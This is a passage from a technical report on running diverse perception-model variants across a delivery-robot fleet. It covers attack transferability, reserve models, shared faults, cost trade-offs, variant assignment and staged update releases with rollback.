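The company in this experiment knows which versions the attacker has, and can set the filter accordingly. A robot operator may not notice that someone has copied the model from a robot and put the robot back on the street. The operator could set the filter to look for attacks on all its other variants, but would then have to check how often the filter blocks ordinary images.

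In a fleet with few variants, many of the other robots run a model the attacker already has. Suppose the operator splits its robots equally among four variants that resist attacks as well as these versions did without the filter. An attacker with one variant fools the quarter of the fleet that runs it and 7% of the rest, or about 30% of the fleet. An attacker with two variants fools half the fleet and 27% of the other half, or about 64%, and an attacker with three fools 84%.

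Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried a similar attack on rewritten copies. Their attacker had full access to several copies, averaged their outputs to partly cancel out the differences, and attacked the average. The attack success rate rose gradually with each additional copy. Copies that combined new seeds with rewriting stayed safer than copies with new seeds alone. The researchers call the investigation preliminary because they had to invent the attack themselves.

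With VeilNN, the share of successful attacks could rise more steeply as an attacker obtains models from more devices. Its designers warn that an attacker might reconstruct the original weights by comparing models from several devices, and they added the layer changes to prevent this. If an attacker reconstructed the weights anyway, the share of successful attacks could jump from 46% to 80%, the rate the designers measured for an attacker who has the original model.

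Most of these results are several years old, and attacks have improved since. Andreina and colleagues cite newer methods that transfer to undefended models almost every time. A curve measured with attacks from 2019 or 2021 probably overstates the fleet's resistance to current ones, so the operator should repeat the test when stronger attacks appear.

### Switching models after an attack

The operator can keep some variants in reserve, instead of running several at once, and switch to one of them when it discovers an attack. It may already have suitable models, since developers usually train many and release only the best. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this collection of nearly equally good models, which statisticians call the Rashomon set. A model belongs to the set if its score on the training objective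 is within a small tolerance of the best model's, which typically means a difference in accuracy of 1% to 3%.

A reserve model helps only if it disagrees with the attacked model on the altered images. Let L(f) be the share of those images that model f gets wrong, and H(f, g) the share on which models f and g give different answers. Then

|L(f) − L(g)| ≤ H(f, g).

If stickers make the current model wrong on 90% of a set of images, and a reserve model gives a different answer on only 20% of the set, the reserve model is wrong on at least 70% of it. The operator can calculate this rate of disagreement, H, without knowing the correct labels, so it can quickly rule out reserve models that are too similar to the current one. A large H does not guarantee that the reserve model is more accurate, because the two models can give different wrong answers.

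Hsu and colleagues tested this mainly on small decision trees, which reach a label through a series of yes-or-no questions. They found every alteration that misled the best tree and tried them on the other trees in the set. The trees that differed most from the best tree on ordinary data tended to resist these alterations most. Ding and colleagues found something similar in networks trained with hidden data. When they treated one of their 50 models as stolen, 25 of the other 49 had a transfer rate below 20%, and all 49 were below 40%. The operator could therefore keep tested replacements ready, but it must store them where someone who steals a robot can't find them.

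Running many different models also reveals more about the training data. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records and gave as many as 200 of them to a program designed to reconstruct the records. The reconstructions improved with more trees, and improved faster when the trees were very different. They found a similar conflict between robustness and privacy in simple neural networks. Reconstructing street photographs from a large perception model is probably much harder, but an operator whose training images show faces or front doors should consider the risk before sending a different model to every robot.

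### Ordinary errors need a separate test

Resistance to attacks is weak evidence that variants will fail on different ordinary images. Slightly changing a model's decision boundary can defeat an attack that depends on the boundary's exact shape, but it doesn't fill a gap in the training images that all the variants share.

Most papers on making variants report how accurate each model is, but not how often two models are wrong about the same unaltered image. The overlap can be large. If two models have the error consistency of about 0.7 that Meding and colleagues measured, and each mislabels 5% of images, they share

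0.05² + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 3.6%.

Each model then makes about 70% of the other's errors. The same two models could easily have a transfer rate below 10% in a test with weak attacks.

The errors of rewritten copies are likely to overlap even more, because the method is meant to preserve the original's labels on ordinary images, including its wrong labels. In a fleet of 1,000 rewritten copies, an attack that fools one copy may fail on others, but nearly all of them may make the same mistakes in bad weather. The operator should count them as one family when applying its share limit, so rewriting alone can't supply the two new families the operator needs.

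Some methods make models less accurate even when there is no attack. If the operator's model mislabels 5% of images and obfuscation raises that to 8.3%, each robot makes about two-thirds more mistakes. That is a large increase to accept for partial protection against an attack that may never happen.

Training families on different data is a more promising way to keep them from making the same errors on ordinary images. The operator could train one family mostly on images from other cities or seasons, or give it a different sensor, and then measure the joint error rate on ordinary images. The operator could still rewrite the copies within each family to protect them against attackers. On traffic signs, Zhang, Xu and colleagues got their lowest transfer rates, between 0.1% and 2.3%, by combining separate training with rewriting.

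## Deciding how many variants to run and which devices get them

An operator with several tested variants has to decide how many to run and which robots should carry each one, and running only one may be the right choice.

### The case for one model

Running one model saves on validation and repairs, and it also lets the operator find rare faults sooner. If a fault appears once in 100,000 robot-days, 1,000 robots running the same model will reveal it after 100 days on average. If the fleet is split evenly among four variants, a fault in one variant will take 400 days on average to appear, because only 250 robots run it. If all four variants have the same fault because their training images share a gap, the operator has to retrain and retest four models.

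A second variant also usually makes more mistakes than the best one. Suppose variant A mislabels 1% of images and variant B mislabels 1.5%. Moving half of the fleet from A to B raises the average to 1.25%, so the robots gain protection against a rare event but make 25% more mistakes every day. The extra mistakes affect people on the streets where the robots run B.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine objections to monoculture, mainly in hiring, and find most of them weak. One objection is that every firm will reject a candidate whom a shared algorithm ranks low. They reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people end up without one however firms rank them. With three candidates, two firms and random rankings, a given candidate has a one in three chance of missing out whether the firms share an algorithm (2 of the 6 possible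 rankings) or not (12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings). They add that a single ranking may make discrimination easier to detect and remove.

The argument about detection applies well to fleets, but the argument about exclusion doesn't, because it depends on a fixed number of jobs. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired everyone above a set score, a candidate would have a better chance with several algorithms. Robots are closer to that case, since one robot's failure to see a pedestrian doesn't help another robot see somebody else. Even so, diversity may do little for pedestrians, because a single miss can injure someone and the average number of misses may not change. If two models each miss a different 1% of pedestrians, a fleet with one model has 1% of people whom no robot sees, while a fleet split evenly between the two has 2% whom half of the robots don't see. The average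 number of misses is the same in both fleets.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that several algorithms together hold more information than one. This favours variety only if the single algorithm is no better than each of the others. They add that one ensemble containing all the algorithms can do at least as well as using them separately, though they are unsure whether firms could build it. A robot can run such an ensemble if its processor is fast enough.

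### Shared faults in separately written programs

A second variant is worth running only if it tends to fail at different times from the first. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of conventional software do this. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on the same million random inputs.

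Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The students worked separately, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults. All the shared faults they analysed involved programs from both universities, so recruiting from two places did not prevent them.

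Avizienis and some of his former students objected that the experiment used a casual development process and classroom programmers. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, run by a team that included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

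Knight and Leveson's data show a benefit from running multiple versions, and they did not conclude that the approach is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a majority vote among three of the programs failed about 19 times less often than the average program alone. If the programs had failed independently, the gain would have been roughly 600-fold. In data from another experiment with 20 programs, the gain ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold depending on which sensor faults the researchers simulated, so an operator has to measure it for its own variants. Six of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs never failed, so anyone who could have picked one of them in advance would not have needed a vote.

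Unlike a voting system, a fleet runs each variant on only some of its devices. If each of the 27 programs had run on its own 27th of a fleet, about 16,500 of the million inputs would have stopped some devices, and about 15,200 of those would have stopped only one program's share. The worst two inputs would each have stopped 8/27 of the fleet, or 30%. With the average program on every device, about 700 inputs would have stopped the whole fleet. Variety would have prevented total failure even though the programs shared many faults, but small failures would have been far more frequent.

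Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most software, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models write code cheaply. An operator could use this approach for the hand-written driving rules around a perception model, but should still test the versions for shared faults, particularly if one language model wrote them all.

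*Mitigating potential deviations*, University of York guidance on autonomous vehicles by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, recommends diversity as a sound principle but advises developers not to assume that failures are independent. It suggests varying the development tools, model architectures and training data, and keeping the test team separate from the development team. It also advises developers to weigh the benefits against the added complexity and larger attack surface.

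### Errors that no extra variant removes

Variants trained on the same images can all fail on the same input. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold study the chance that k models, each accurate overall, are all wrong about one particular input (*Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026). If each model were trained on its own independent dataset and were wrong about that input with probability q, the chance would be qᵏ. If the models share a single dataset, the chance can be much higher, because the dataset may contain nothing that resembles the input.

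Suppose 1 in 1,000 street images shows a mobility scooter. A random training set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none, and every variant trained on it may then get scooters wrong. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 images, and 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, lowering the chance of a joint error to γ requires a dataset larger by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). The proof holds for any number of models below 1/(2ε), where ε is the error rate allowed for each, so training up to 49 models with 1% errors would not avoid this requirement.

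Real perception models learn from far more images than this, but the gaps in their training data are often systematic. An operator that collects images only in summer will never fill a gap for snow by collecting more summer images.

More variants do help with other errors that depend on the random seed, where one training run gets an input right and another gets it wrong with the same data. Cohen and colleagues show that the chance of a joint error falls exponentially with the number of models if the training method is replicable, meaning that with a fixed seed it nearly always produces the same model even from a different sample. Ordinary neural network training isn't guaranteed to be replicable. They also show, in a simple setting where a perfect model exists, that two models trained on separate halves of the data can have a lower joint error rate than one model trained on all of it. But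 each of the two models may be less accurate on its own, as happened when Andreina and colleagues trained models on slices of their data.

The operator can roughly separate the two kinds of error by training one model ten times with different seeds. Another variant may help with images that only some of the ten models get wrong. Fixing errors on images that all ten get wrong probably requires new data, or at least a different architecture or sensor.

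### What another variant costs

Suppose stopping all 1,000 robots at once costs $1,000,000, the equivalent of 20,000 robot-hours of blocked pavement at $50 an hour. As in the earlier beta-factor example, harm grows with the square of the number of robots that stop, each variant has 0.0365 shared failures a year, and a fifth of those failures stop every variant at once. Maintaining and validating each variant costs $10,000 a year.

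With k equal variants, failures of a single variant happen k times as often across the fleet, but each does only 1/k² of the harm, so their total cost falls to 1/k. Let L be the cost of losing the whole fleet, r the yearly rate of shared failures, s the fraction common to all variants, and c the yearly cost of a variant. The total yearly cost is

C(k) = ck + rL[s + (1 − s)/k].

| Variants | Failures common to all | Failures of one variant | Upkeep | Total per year |
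|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,300 | $29,200 | $10,000 | $46,500 |
| 2 | $7,300 | $14,600 | $20,000 | $41,900 |
| 3 | $7,300 | $9,700 | $30,000 | $47,000 |
| 4 | $7,300 | $7,300 | $40,000 | $54,600 |

Running two variants costs the least in this case. Adding a second variant saves money if a variant costs less than $14,600 a year, but adding a third saves money only if a variant costs less than about $4,900 a year. If more than 45% of shared failures affect both variants, the operator should stay with one.

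The cheapest number of variants also depends heavily on β, the fraction of a robot's failures that are shared, which is 10% in this calculation. One variant is cheapest if β is 1%, and four are cheapest if it is 50%.

The 30% share limit requires at least four variants, which cost $12,700 a year more than two. The limit ensures that the failure of one variant never stops more than 300 robots. The operator has to pay the extra cost if the city cannot cope with more than 300 blocked robots, but might reconsider the limit if it was only a rough guess.

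### When a weak variant makes things worse

The calculation assumes that all variants are equally reliable. If the second variant has more than about 1.6 times as many failures of its own as the first, an equal split is worse than running the first variant alone. The operator can reduce this disadvantage slightly by giving the less reliable variant fewer robots.

Simulations of computer networks show a similar effect. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) modelled an attacker who breaks into an office network of 2,003 computers and moves from one to the next. When all the computers ran the same operating system, the attacker ended up controlling 37% of the applications. When half switched to a second system that was twice as likely to be vulnerable, the figure rose to 45%. In another comparison, the attacker did 1.5 times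 as much damage to a network with ten weak implementations of each program as to one with a single good implementation of each.

Diversity also made no difference to the average damage when all the implementations were equally vulnerable and the attacker could exploit a fixed fraction of the flaws. It did make the damage rise gradually with the attacker's strength, rather than in sudden jumps as in the monoculture. When the attacker had two exploits for each program, going from one implementation to ten didn't improve security significantly. Each implementation had a 20% chance of being vulnerable, so ten of them had about two flaws, and the attacker could exploit both. Security improved fastest between 20 and 60 implementations and more slowly after that.

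Few robot operators could afford 20 perception models. The simulated attacks also spread from computer to computer, unlike a sticker on a lamp post, and many of the model's settings are assumptions. The result about quality should still hold more widely, because it depends only on the added variant being worse. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning in their survey of cyber-physical systems.

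### Several models in one robot

The operator could instead put all its models on every robot and take a majority vote. Suppose it has three models that each mislabel 50 of 1,000 test images. Exactly one model is wrong on 90 images, exactly two are wrong on 18, and all three are wrong on 8. Assume that every robot meets the same scene, and that a robot stops if its single model gives a wrong label or, when it uses voting, if the correct label doesn't win a majority.

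| Models that are wrong | Images | One variant per robot | All three vote in each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | A third of the fleet stops | No robot stops |
| Two | 18 | Two-thirds stop | All stop |
| Three | 8 | All stop | All stop |

Voting cuts the average failure rate from 5% to 2.6%, but the number of images that stop the entire fleet rises from 8 to 26. If harm grows with the square of the number of stopped robots, voting and separate variants happen to do equal harm in this example, and each does about half as much as a single model. Voting also takes three times the computation on each robot, and anyone who steals one robot gets all three models. The ensemble that Hedden and Raghavan suggest can therefore be at least as accurate as separate variants and still leave the fleet more exposed to a total stoppage.

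Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, studied voting inside one vehicle. They trained three networks to recognise German traffic signs and measured an average error overlap of 0.44. To imitate attacks and hardware faults, they damaged some of the weights, which reduced accuracy from 92–96% to 75–77%. They calculated how reliable a system would be if its models were compromised after about 25 minutes on average. In "rejuvenation", the vehicle reloads one model from safe storage at fixed intervals (five minutes in this study), whether or not the model seems damaged.

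| Models in the vehicle | Reliability without rejuvenation | Reliability with rejuvenation |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Two models beat three in the calculation because a two-model system skips any decision its models disagree on, and the calculation doesn't count skips as errors. A pavement robot that skips a decision may have to stop, so its operator should also count skips before choosing two models over three.

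Wen and colleagues also drove simulated cars along eight routes, five times each. Cars with three models collided in 33 of the 40 runs without rejuvenation and in none with it. Both groups had three models, so the result shows that reloading them helps, but not whether three are better than one. The test was extreme, since a model was compromised every 8 seconds on average and the cars reloaded one every 3 seconds. With 9 seconds between reloads, cars collided in three of five runs on one route. They assumed that the voting program never fails, and they did not measure energy use or cost.

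Voting also needs a rule for disagreements. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experimental self-driving golf cart that measured distance with both a stereo camera and a laser scanner. Two measurements could not produce a majority, so the cart relied on the laser and used the camera as a check. This kind of rule loses some of the benefit of diversity because the system follows the trusted sensor even when that sensor is wrong.

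### Which robots get which variant

Once the operator has chosen to run separate variants, it can reduce harm further by distributing them carefully, at almost no extra cost. The simplest plan is to assign one variant to each district, which makes maintenance easy but means a single flaw can stop every robot in a district. Mixing variants within each district keeps some robots working everywhere when one variant fails. If a perfect mix is impossible, the operator should first mix variants among the robots that provide the most critical services, such as medicine deliveries to a hospital.

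Mixing variants is not enough if an intruder can move from one device to another. Computer scientists treat this as a graph colouring problem, in which each device is a point, each connection an attack could use is a line, and each variant is a colour. The aim is to give connected devices different colours, so that an exploit for one variant can't pass to the next device. *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms* (O'Donnell and Sethu, 2004) presents ways for devices to do this among themselves and simulates them on a network taken from a university's email records. In the simulations, combinations of assignment strategies resisted attacks better than any single strategy.

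Garcia-Lebron, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Node Diversification in Complex Networks by Decentralized Coloring*, use a simple procedure:

1. Give every device a random variant.
2. Pick a device at random and check which variants its neighbours run.
3. If any neighbour has the same variant, switch the device to the variant least common among its neighbours.
4. Repeat until the number of connections between devices with the same variant stops falling.

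The measure of success is the size of the largest group of connected devices running the same variant, because that is how far one exploit could spread. In two simulated networks of 1,000 devices, with an average of 12 to 15 connections per device, ten variants were enough to give nearly all neighbours different variants. Networks made up of tightly connected communities were harder to diversify.

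This example applies both ideas to 12 robots in three districts, North, Centre and South. The four robots in each district form a ring, and each exchanges data with its two neighbours. The fourth robot in North also connects to the first in Centre, and the fourth in Centre connects to the first in South.

| Layout | North | Centre | South | Most robots one flaw can stop in a district | Most robots one exploit can reach |
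|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variant everywhere | A A A A | A A A A | A A A A | 4 | 12 |
| One variant per district | A A A A | B B B B | C C C C | 4 | 4 |
| Mixed, ignoring connections | A B C C | C A A B | B B A C | 2 | 3 |
| Mixed, with neighbours different | A B A C | B A B C | A C B C | 2 | 1 |

In the last three layouts, the failure of one variant always stops four robots. If harm grows with the square of the number of robots stopped in each district, that failure causes 4² = 16 units of harm when each district runs its own variant, and 2² + 1² + 1² = 6 units in either mixed layout. If all four robots in a district were connected to one another, giving neighbours different variants would take at least four variants.

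In the last layout, both connections between districts run through a robot with variant C, so a flaw in C would cut all three districts off from one another. Caballero and others (2008), in *Would Diversity Really Increase the Robustness of the Routing Infrastructure*, colour internet routers so that the remaining routers stay as well connected as possible when every router of one colour fails. An operator whose robots relay each other's messages has to balance the two aims.

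Colouring helps only if the variants differ in the software that the intruder exploits. If robots have different perception models but the same radio software, the same attack on the radio can work on all of them. Even different products may share flaws. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (Li, Feng and Hankin, 2018) estimates this overlap from public vulnerability records. Of all the vulnerabilities recorded for Windows 8.1 or Windows 10, 70% affected both, while Windows 10 had no recorded vulnerabilities in common with Ubuntu 14.04, a version of Linux.

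In an example with eight computers and two alternating products, they calculate that an intruder with one exploit has no chance of reaching the target if the products share no vulnerabilities. If the exploit has a 50% chance of working on the other product, the chance of reaching the target is about 12.5%. It rises to about 50% if some computers also run a second service and the intruder has an exploit for that too.

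### Chips that tie a variant to a device class

Some robots can't run every variant. A model may need more memory than an older robot has, or use operations that the robot's chip doesn't support. Li and colleagues addressed a similar problem in factories, where some old machines can run only one product and company rules forbid certain combinations. Their method sets the products on those machines first, then looks for the best assignment for the rest. It finds solutions for networks of up to 10,000 computers within seconds or minutes.

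Suppose the fleet has 700 newer robots and 300 older ones, and the operator has four unrelated variants, of which only D fits the older robots. D goes on all 300 older robots, which reaches the 30% share limit, and the other three go on 233 or 234 newer robots each. If there were 400 older robots, D would exceed the limit, and the operator would have to develop a second small variant or replace 100 of the older robots. Compressing variant A to fit the older robots wouldn't help if A already had its full share, because the compressed version would be a near-copy of A and count toward the same family's share.

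The older robots should also be spread across every district. If they all serve the district where the company started, a flaw in D will stop every delivery there, even though D runs on only 30% of the fleet.

Tying a variant to a chip also makes faults harder to trace. If D runs on every older robot and no others, the operator can't tell from its logs whether a problem comes from the model or the chip. The operator can find out by running D on a few newer robots on a test bench, where they don't count towards D's share of the fleet.

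## Releasing updates without exposing the whole fleet

However carefully the operator divides its robots among variants, a bad update to one variant can still stop every robot that runs it, and a bad update to shared code can stop them all. The operator can limit both by releasing each update in steps:

1. Engineers compare the new model with the current one on recorded images.
2. The new model runs silently on the robots, beside the current one, and has no control over them.
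3. The operator installs it in release rings, groups of robots that each receive the update before the next group does.
4. The operator halts the release if the results break a rule written beforehand.
5. Robots that have the bad version roll back to the previous one.
6. After the release, a hold-back group stays on the last good version.

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from web services, simulations and single streams of data, so applying it to robots requires some judgement.

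### Comparing the models on recorded images

Engineers run the current and new models on the same images and compare them separately for each condition, since a better average can hide a worse result in rain. If they released the new model whenever no condition showed a statistically significant decline, a worse model would be more likely to pass when tested on fewer images, because declines are harder to detect in small samples.

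Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, recommend a non-inferiority test, which demands evidence that any decline is tolerable. Let D be the measured change in accuracy, σ its standard error, ε the largest decline the operator will accept, and z = 1.645 for 95% confidence. The two rules are

no detected harm: D + zσ ≥ −ε

non-inferiority: D − zσ ≥ −ε.

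Suppose that on 2,000 images of wet paving, the new model corrects 45 of the old model's errors and makes 55 new ones. Accuracy falls by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. If the operator accepts a decline of up to one point, the new model passes the first rule (−0.5 + 0.8 is above −1) but fails the second (−0.5 − 0.8 is below it). If the rates of corrected and new errors were the same on 8,000 images, the standard error would halve and the model would pass both.

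In a simulation with 32 conditions and 512 examples of each, a new model's performance fell slightly more than allowed in one condition. The first rule released the model in 99.7% of trials, and the second, stricter rule released it in 2.6%. The second rule also blocks good models when data are scarce, and in tests on images of digits it kept the old model every time. Engineers need fresh images for each attempt. Testing 100 harmful candidates on the same data, without correcting for the number of attempts, let at least one pass 97.5% of the time.

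A comparison on a server can also miss faults that arise on the robot's chip. *Intelligence per Iteration* (2026) tested models that repeat one calculation many times, and found that a standard 8-bit build of a maze-solving model gave wrong answers, with no error message, on 10 of 13 devices with Snapdragon chips. Of 46 faulty builds, 30 worked correctly when simulated on an ordinary computer. The operator should therefore repeat the comparison on a bench robot of every device class.

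### Running the new model silently

In silent running, a robot gives each camera image to both the current model and the new one, acts on the current model's label and records where the new model disagrees. This tests the new model on real streets, with dirty lenses and hot processors. It can also provide far more experience than a release to a small ring, because all 1,000 robots can take part without depending on the new model.

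However, the robots need enough spare computing power to run two models, and the operator has to judge the disagreements between them. A robot that processes 10 images a second for eight hours sees 288,000 images. If the models disagree on 0.5% of them, each robot produces 1,440 disagreements a day and the fleet produces 1.4 million, so the operator can review only a sample. Silent running also doesn't reveal errors that both models make, or what would have happened if the robot had acted on the new model's label and braked. Installing a silent model is itself an update that could fill a robot's memory or crash its runtime, so it too should go to a few robots first.

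Some checks can run without live images. *Nexus* (2026) describes a system that sends test prompts to phones and computers after they install a model, compares the replies with expected answers, and records speed and battery temperature. If a build fails to load on a device, the system stops recommending it for that device. A robot's new model could be required to pass a similar check before it takes control.

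### What release rings can detect

If a defect appears with probability λ per robot per day, the chance of seeing it at least once in N device-days is

1 − (1 − λ)ᴺ.

For a 95% chance, N has to be about 3/λ. A defect that appears once in 10,000 device-days therefore needs about 30,000 device-days.

| Defect appears once in | Device-days needed | With 10 robots | With 100 robots | With 1,000 robots |
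|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 device-days | 300 | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000 device-days | 3,000 | 300 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 device-days | 30,000 | 3,000 days | 300 days | 30 days |

Suppose the operator installs an update on 10 robots for 3 days, then on 100 for a week, then on 300 for another week, and finally on all 1,000. The first three stages, or release rings, accumulate 30 + 700 + 2,100 = 2,830 device-days in 17 days. A defect that appears once in 100 device-days will almost certainly show up in that time, and one that appears once in 1,000 has a 94% chance of doing so. For one in 10,000, the chance is only 25%, so the operator will usually find such a defect only after full release.

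These figures assume that engineers recognise the defect the first time they see it. If the stops it causes look like any others, engineers have to detect a rise in the rate of stops instead. Suppose robots already stop unexpectedly on 1% of days and the update raises this to 1.1%. The update adds only one stop per 1,000 device-days, but detecting the rise reliably takes about 227,000 device-days on each version, not 3,000. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta's system for checking server releases can skip some checks on the smallest groups for this reason.

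The arithmetic also holds only if robots meet the trigger independently. Suppose low sun on wet paving triggers the defect, and such light covers the whole city on 1% of days. Then 17 days of rings have a 16% chance of including a day with such light, so the defect would probably first appear after the whole fleet had the new version. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 300 days. Larger rings don't help, but testing the update on recordings from earlier days with such light does, and so does including robots from another city in the rings.

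Each ring should contain every device class and both busy and quiet districts. An operator with several variants can also update them on different dates, so a mistake in a shared tool reaches one variant before the others. Weights, thresholds and maps should go through the same rings as code. KL and colleagues report that every configuration change at Meta has to pass the same health checks as a code change.

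### Stopping rules and rollback

Some events, such as a collision or a robot that won't restart, should halt a release at once. For other events, the operator compares updated robots with similar ones on the old version over the same hours. KL and colleagues prefer this comparison to fixed limits for many measures, because daily and weekly patterns affect both groups alike. The rule for halting a release also has to cover missing data, since a robot that fails to start sends no error reports.

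Engineers learn to ignore alarms that are often false. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, whose complaints included alert fatigue and the difficulty of choosing thresholds. Meta cut its false-alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, partly by letting engineers try a proposed check on 30 days of past data before using it.

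Frequent checking causes false alarms too. If the operator tests each day's results at the usual 5% level, a harmless update has a 51% chance of failing at least once in 14 days. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) develops confidence intervals that remain valid however often the operator checks them. The method also allows for units that join at different times and treatments that change when an event happens. Both matter for rings, because an update that slowly fills a robot's memory can look harmless on day three and crash the robot on day five.

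Somebody must have the authority to stop the release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for a named authority and a written stop condition. It also calls for a record of both versions' hashes, the exposure and the reason for any rollback, and says a new version shouldn't alter itself during the trial. A robot that retrains its own model overnight would break this last rule, because the model in the ring would no longer be the one engineers had tested.

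To allow rollback, a robot commonly has two storage areas. It installs the new version in one, keeps the old version in the other, and switches back if the new one doesn't start properly. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) attributes unsafe updates to incomplete versions of this arrangement, too little free space and untested rollbacks. It recommends cutting the power during an update to see whether the device recovers. If rollback protection is on, the operator also needs a newly signed manifest for the old version and should prepare it before the release.

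Rollback can't undo a collision, and it brings back any flaw the update had fixed. It also doesn't help when something other than the model caused the problem. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests each retrained model in two stages and chooses a response based on why the model failed. After a drop in quality, the system pauses retraining but allows an emergency override. If the input data are corrupted, it forbids retraining until the data recover or a long time limit expires, so that the model doesn't learn from the corruption. A bad batch of camera lenses, for example, would corrupt the robots' input data.

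Testing in stages didn't always help in their experiments. When one retraining was penalized no more than one wrong prediction, removing the staged test improved results on 11 of 13 data streams. But their score counts errors one by one, for one model at a time, so it gives no extra weight to 1,000 robots failing together. Preventing such simultaneous failures is the main reason for using rings.

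### The hold-back group

A hold-back group, which stays on the old version, lets the operator keep comparing versions after the release. Without one, the operator can't easily tell whether more robots are stopping because of the update or because winter has begun. The operator should choose the group at random within each district and device class, or the comparison will mix the effect of the version with the effects of location and hardware.

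Suppose 50 robots stay on the old version and stop unexpectedly on 1% of days. A month is enough to show clearly if the new version doubles that rate, but even a year is too short to show an increase to 1.1%. These robots therefore help detect moderate problems that develop slowly, but few rare ones. They also keep a small part of the service running if the new version fails suddenly, and show that the old version still works with the current servers and maps.

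People who meet these 50 robots are still exposed to the old version's known faults, so the operator should update the group once the new version has a good record. It shouldn't withhold urgent security fixes from the group. The old and new versions usually count towards the same family's share limit because they are likely to be near-copies.

### Telling one faulty robot from a shared fault

When a robot stops, the operator needs to know whether to send a mechanic or halt the release. Telemetry should include the model version, device class, location, weather and hardware parts, so that engineers can see what the affected robots have in common.

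*Nazar* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated this for models on mobile devices. After each image, the device reports whether the model's confidence was below a threshold, usually 0.9, along with details such as location and weather. A central program looks for details that often accompany low confidence and ranks them by risk ratio, the rate of low confidence among images with that detail divided by the rate among images without it. It then counts the low-confidence images that the top-ranked detail explains as confident, and checks whether the next detail still matters.

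The same steps work for stopped robots. Suppose 200 robots run version 4.3 and 800 run version 4.2, and heavy rain falls one day on only the harbour district.

| | Version 4.3 | Version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped in the harbour district | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Stopped elsewhere | 1 of 100 | 7 of 700 |
| Total | 21 of 200 | 27 of 800 |

Robots with version 4.3 stopped three times as often as the others, but no more often once the program sets aside the 40 stops in the harbour, which has a risk ratio of 20. Keeping robots out of the harbour until the rain ended would have helped both versions, while halting the release would have achieved nothing.

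Nazar then adapts a separate model for each cause. On street photographs with artificial rain, snow and fog, this was 10% to 19% more accurate on average than continually adapting a single model to everything. It was no better than a single model in one test with moderate weather effects and an uneven mix of animal species at each location. The analysis found the right causes for seven of the eight weather combinations tested. Individual warnings were much less reliable, so the system needs many devices.

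If a batch of the robots' lenses is faulty but the reports don't include the lens maker, the program may attribute the fault to a location or a device type instead. A model that is wrong with high confidence triggers no warning, so the operator should also log collisions, manual rescues and complaints.

Nazar seems to have no direct successor, but *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) addresses a similar problem. It distinguishes between worn sensors, changed data, cyberattacks, hardware faults and overheating, identifying each correctly in 94% to 96% of test cases. The hardest pairs to tell apart were sensor wear and changed data, and hardware faults and overheating. Isolating the root cause is still difficult in practice, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry reports, found that it was the challenge people reported most often. The review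 recommends deliberately introducing faults to check whether the monitoring detects them.

### When a repair cannot wait

Slow release protects robots from a bad update but leaves them exposed for longer to any flaw the update fixes. In the 17-day schedule, the fleet waits a total of 14,170 robot-days for the new version. That delay may be acceptable when the update brings a small gain in accuracy, but not when it fixes a flaw that criminals are already using.

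The emergency repair of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, shows the risks of both releasing and delaying a fix. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software. The security team "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice", and work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw, and Calif showed that attackers could use it to take over servers.

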